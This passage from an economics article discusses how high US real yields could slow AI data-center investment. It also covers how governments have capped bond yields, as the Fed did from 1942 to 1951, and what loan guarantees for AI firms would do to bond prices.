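High real yields could slow AI indirectly by hurting economic growth. Ashok Bhatia, chief investment officer at the asset manager Neuberger, estimates that this harm begins when US real yields reach 3% to 4%. In August he told Robertson that yields were still below that range but close enough to be a warning. By early December the 30-year real yield was within the range and the 10-year was just below it. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which companies cut in a recession. A weak economy would therefore leave them with less to spend on data centers just as they had begun to need outside money.

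Bhatia's range is one investor's rough judgment. It fits the end of the dot-com boom, when real yields were near 4%, and growth slowed sharply the next year. But telecom companies had also overbuilt, so the boom might have ended even at lower yields.

### When a government overrides the price of capital

A government that considers AI vital, for instance to national defense, can stop high bond yields from limiting how much of it gets built. The United States held down yields on its own debt from 1942 to 1951. To keep the government's war debt cheap, the Federal Reserve promised to hold the yield on short-term Treasury bills at 0.375% and the yield on long-term Treasury bonds at or below 2.5%.

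The Fed enforced the cap by offering to buy bonds at a fixed price. Suppose investors wanted a higher return and would pay only $95 for a $100 bond paying 2.5% a year. The Fed would buy it for $100, so nobody had a reason to sell for less, and the yield stayed at 2.5%. Because the Fed could create the money it needed, it could keep buying for as long as it was willing to accept the consequences.

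Capping yields doesn't create savings. At a yield of 2.5%, the government and other borrowers may want more workers and steel than savers are willing to give up, so these have to be allocated by some means other than the interest rate. During World War II, the government rationed consumer goods, controlled prices and banned most nonessential construction. Households had little to buy, and in 1943 and 1944 they saved about a quarter of their income after tax.

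After the war, the government lifted most of these controls but kept the cap on long-term yields. Consumer prices rose by about 14% in 1947, so someone who held a 2.5% bond lost about a tenth of its purchasing power that year. The Fed stopped fixing the rate on Treasury bills in 1947. When inflation returned during the Korean War, the Fed fought the Treasury for the freedom to raise rates, and the two ended the cap in March 1951.

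In 2026 the US Treasury bought back $6 billion of its own bonds to push long-term yields down, a much weaker measure than the Fed's wartime bond buying. Townsend says it didn't work. The purchase covered less than 0.02% of the federal debt, which is more than $40 trillion. The wartime Fed moved yields because investors knew it would buy without limit.

If a government's only goal were more data centers, it could leave Treasury yields alone and lend to AI companies itself, or guarantee their debt. If CoreWeave borrowed $10 billion at 15%, it would pay $1.5 billion a year in interest. With a federal guarantee it might pay 5.5%, or $550 million. The guarantee would move the risk of default to taxpayers, and data centers would still compete with homebuilders for electricians. To protect data centers from that competition, the government would need something like the wartime limits on other construction.

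Such policies would also change what can be inferred from bond yields. Guarantees would let AI companies borrow more, which would raise Treasury yields even if nobody had become more optimistic about AI. Under a cap, the yield would stay where the central bank had put it even if investors became certain of explosive growth. Their beliefs might then show up in prices the government didn't control, such as those of land or AI shares, or in how many bonds the central bank had to buy.
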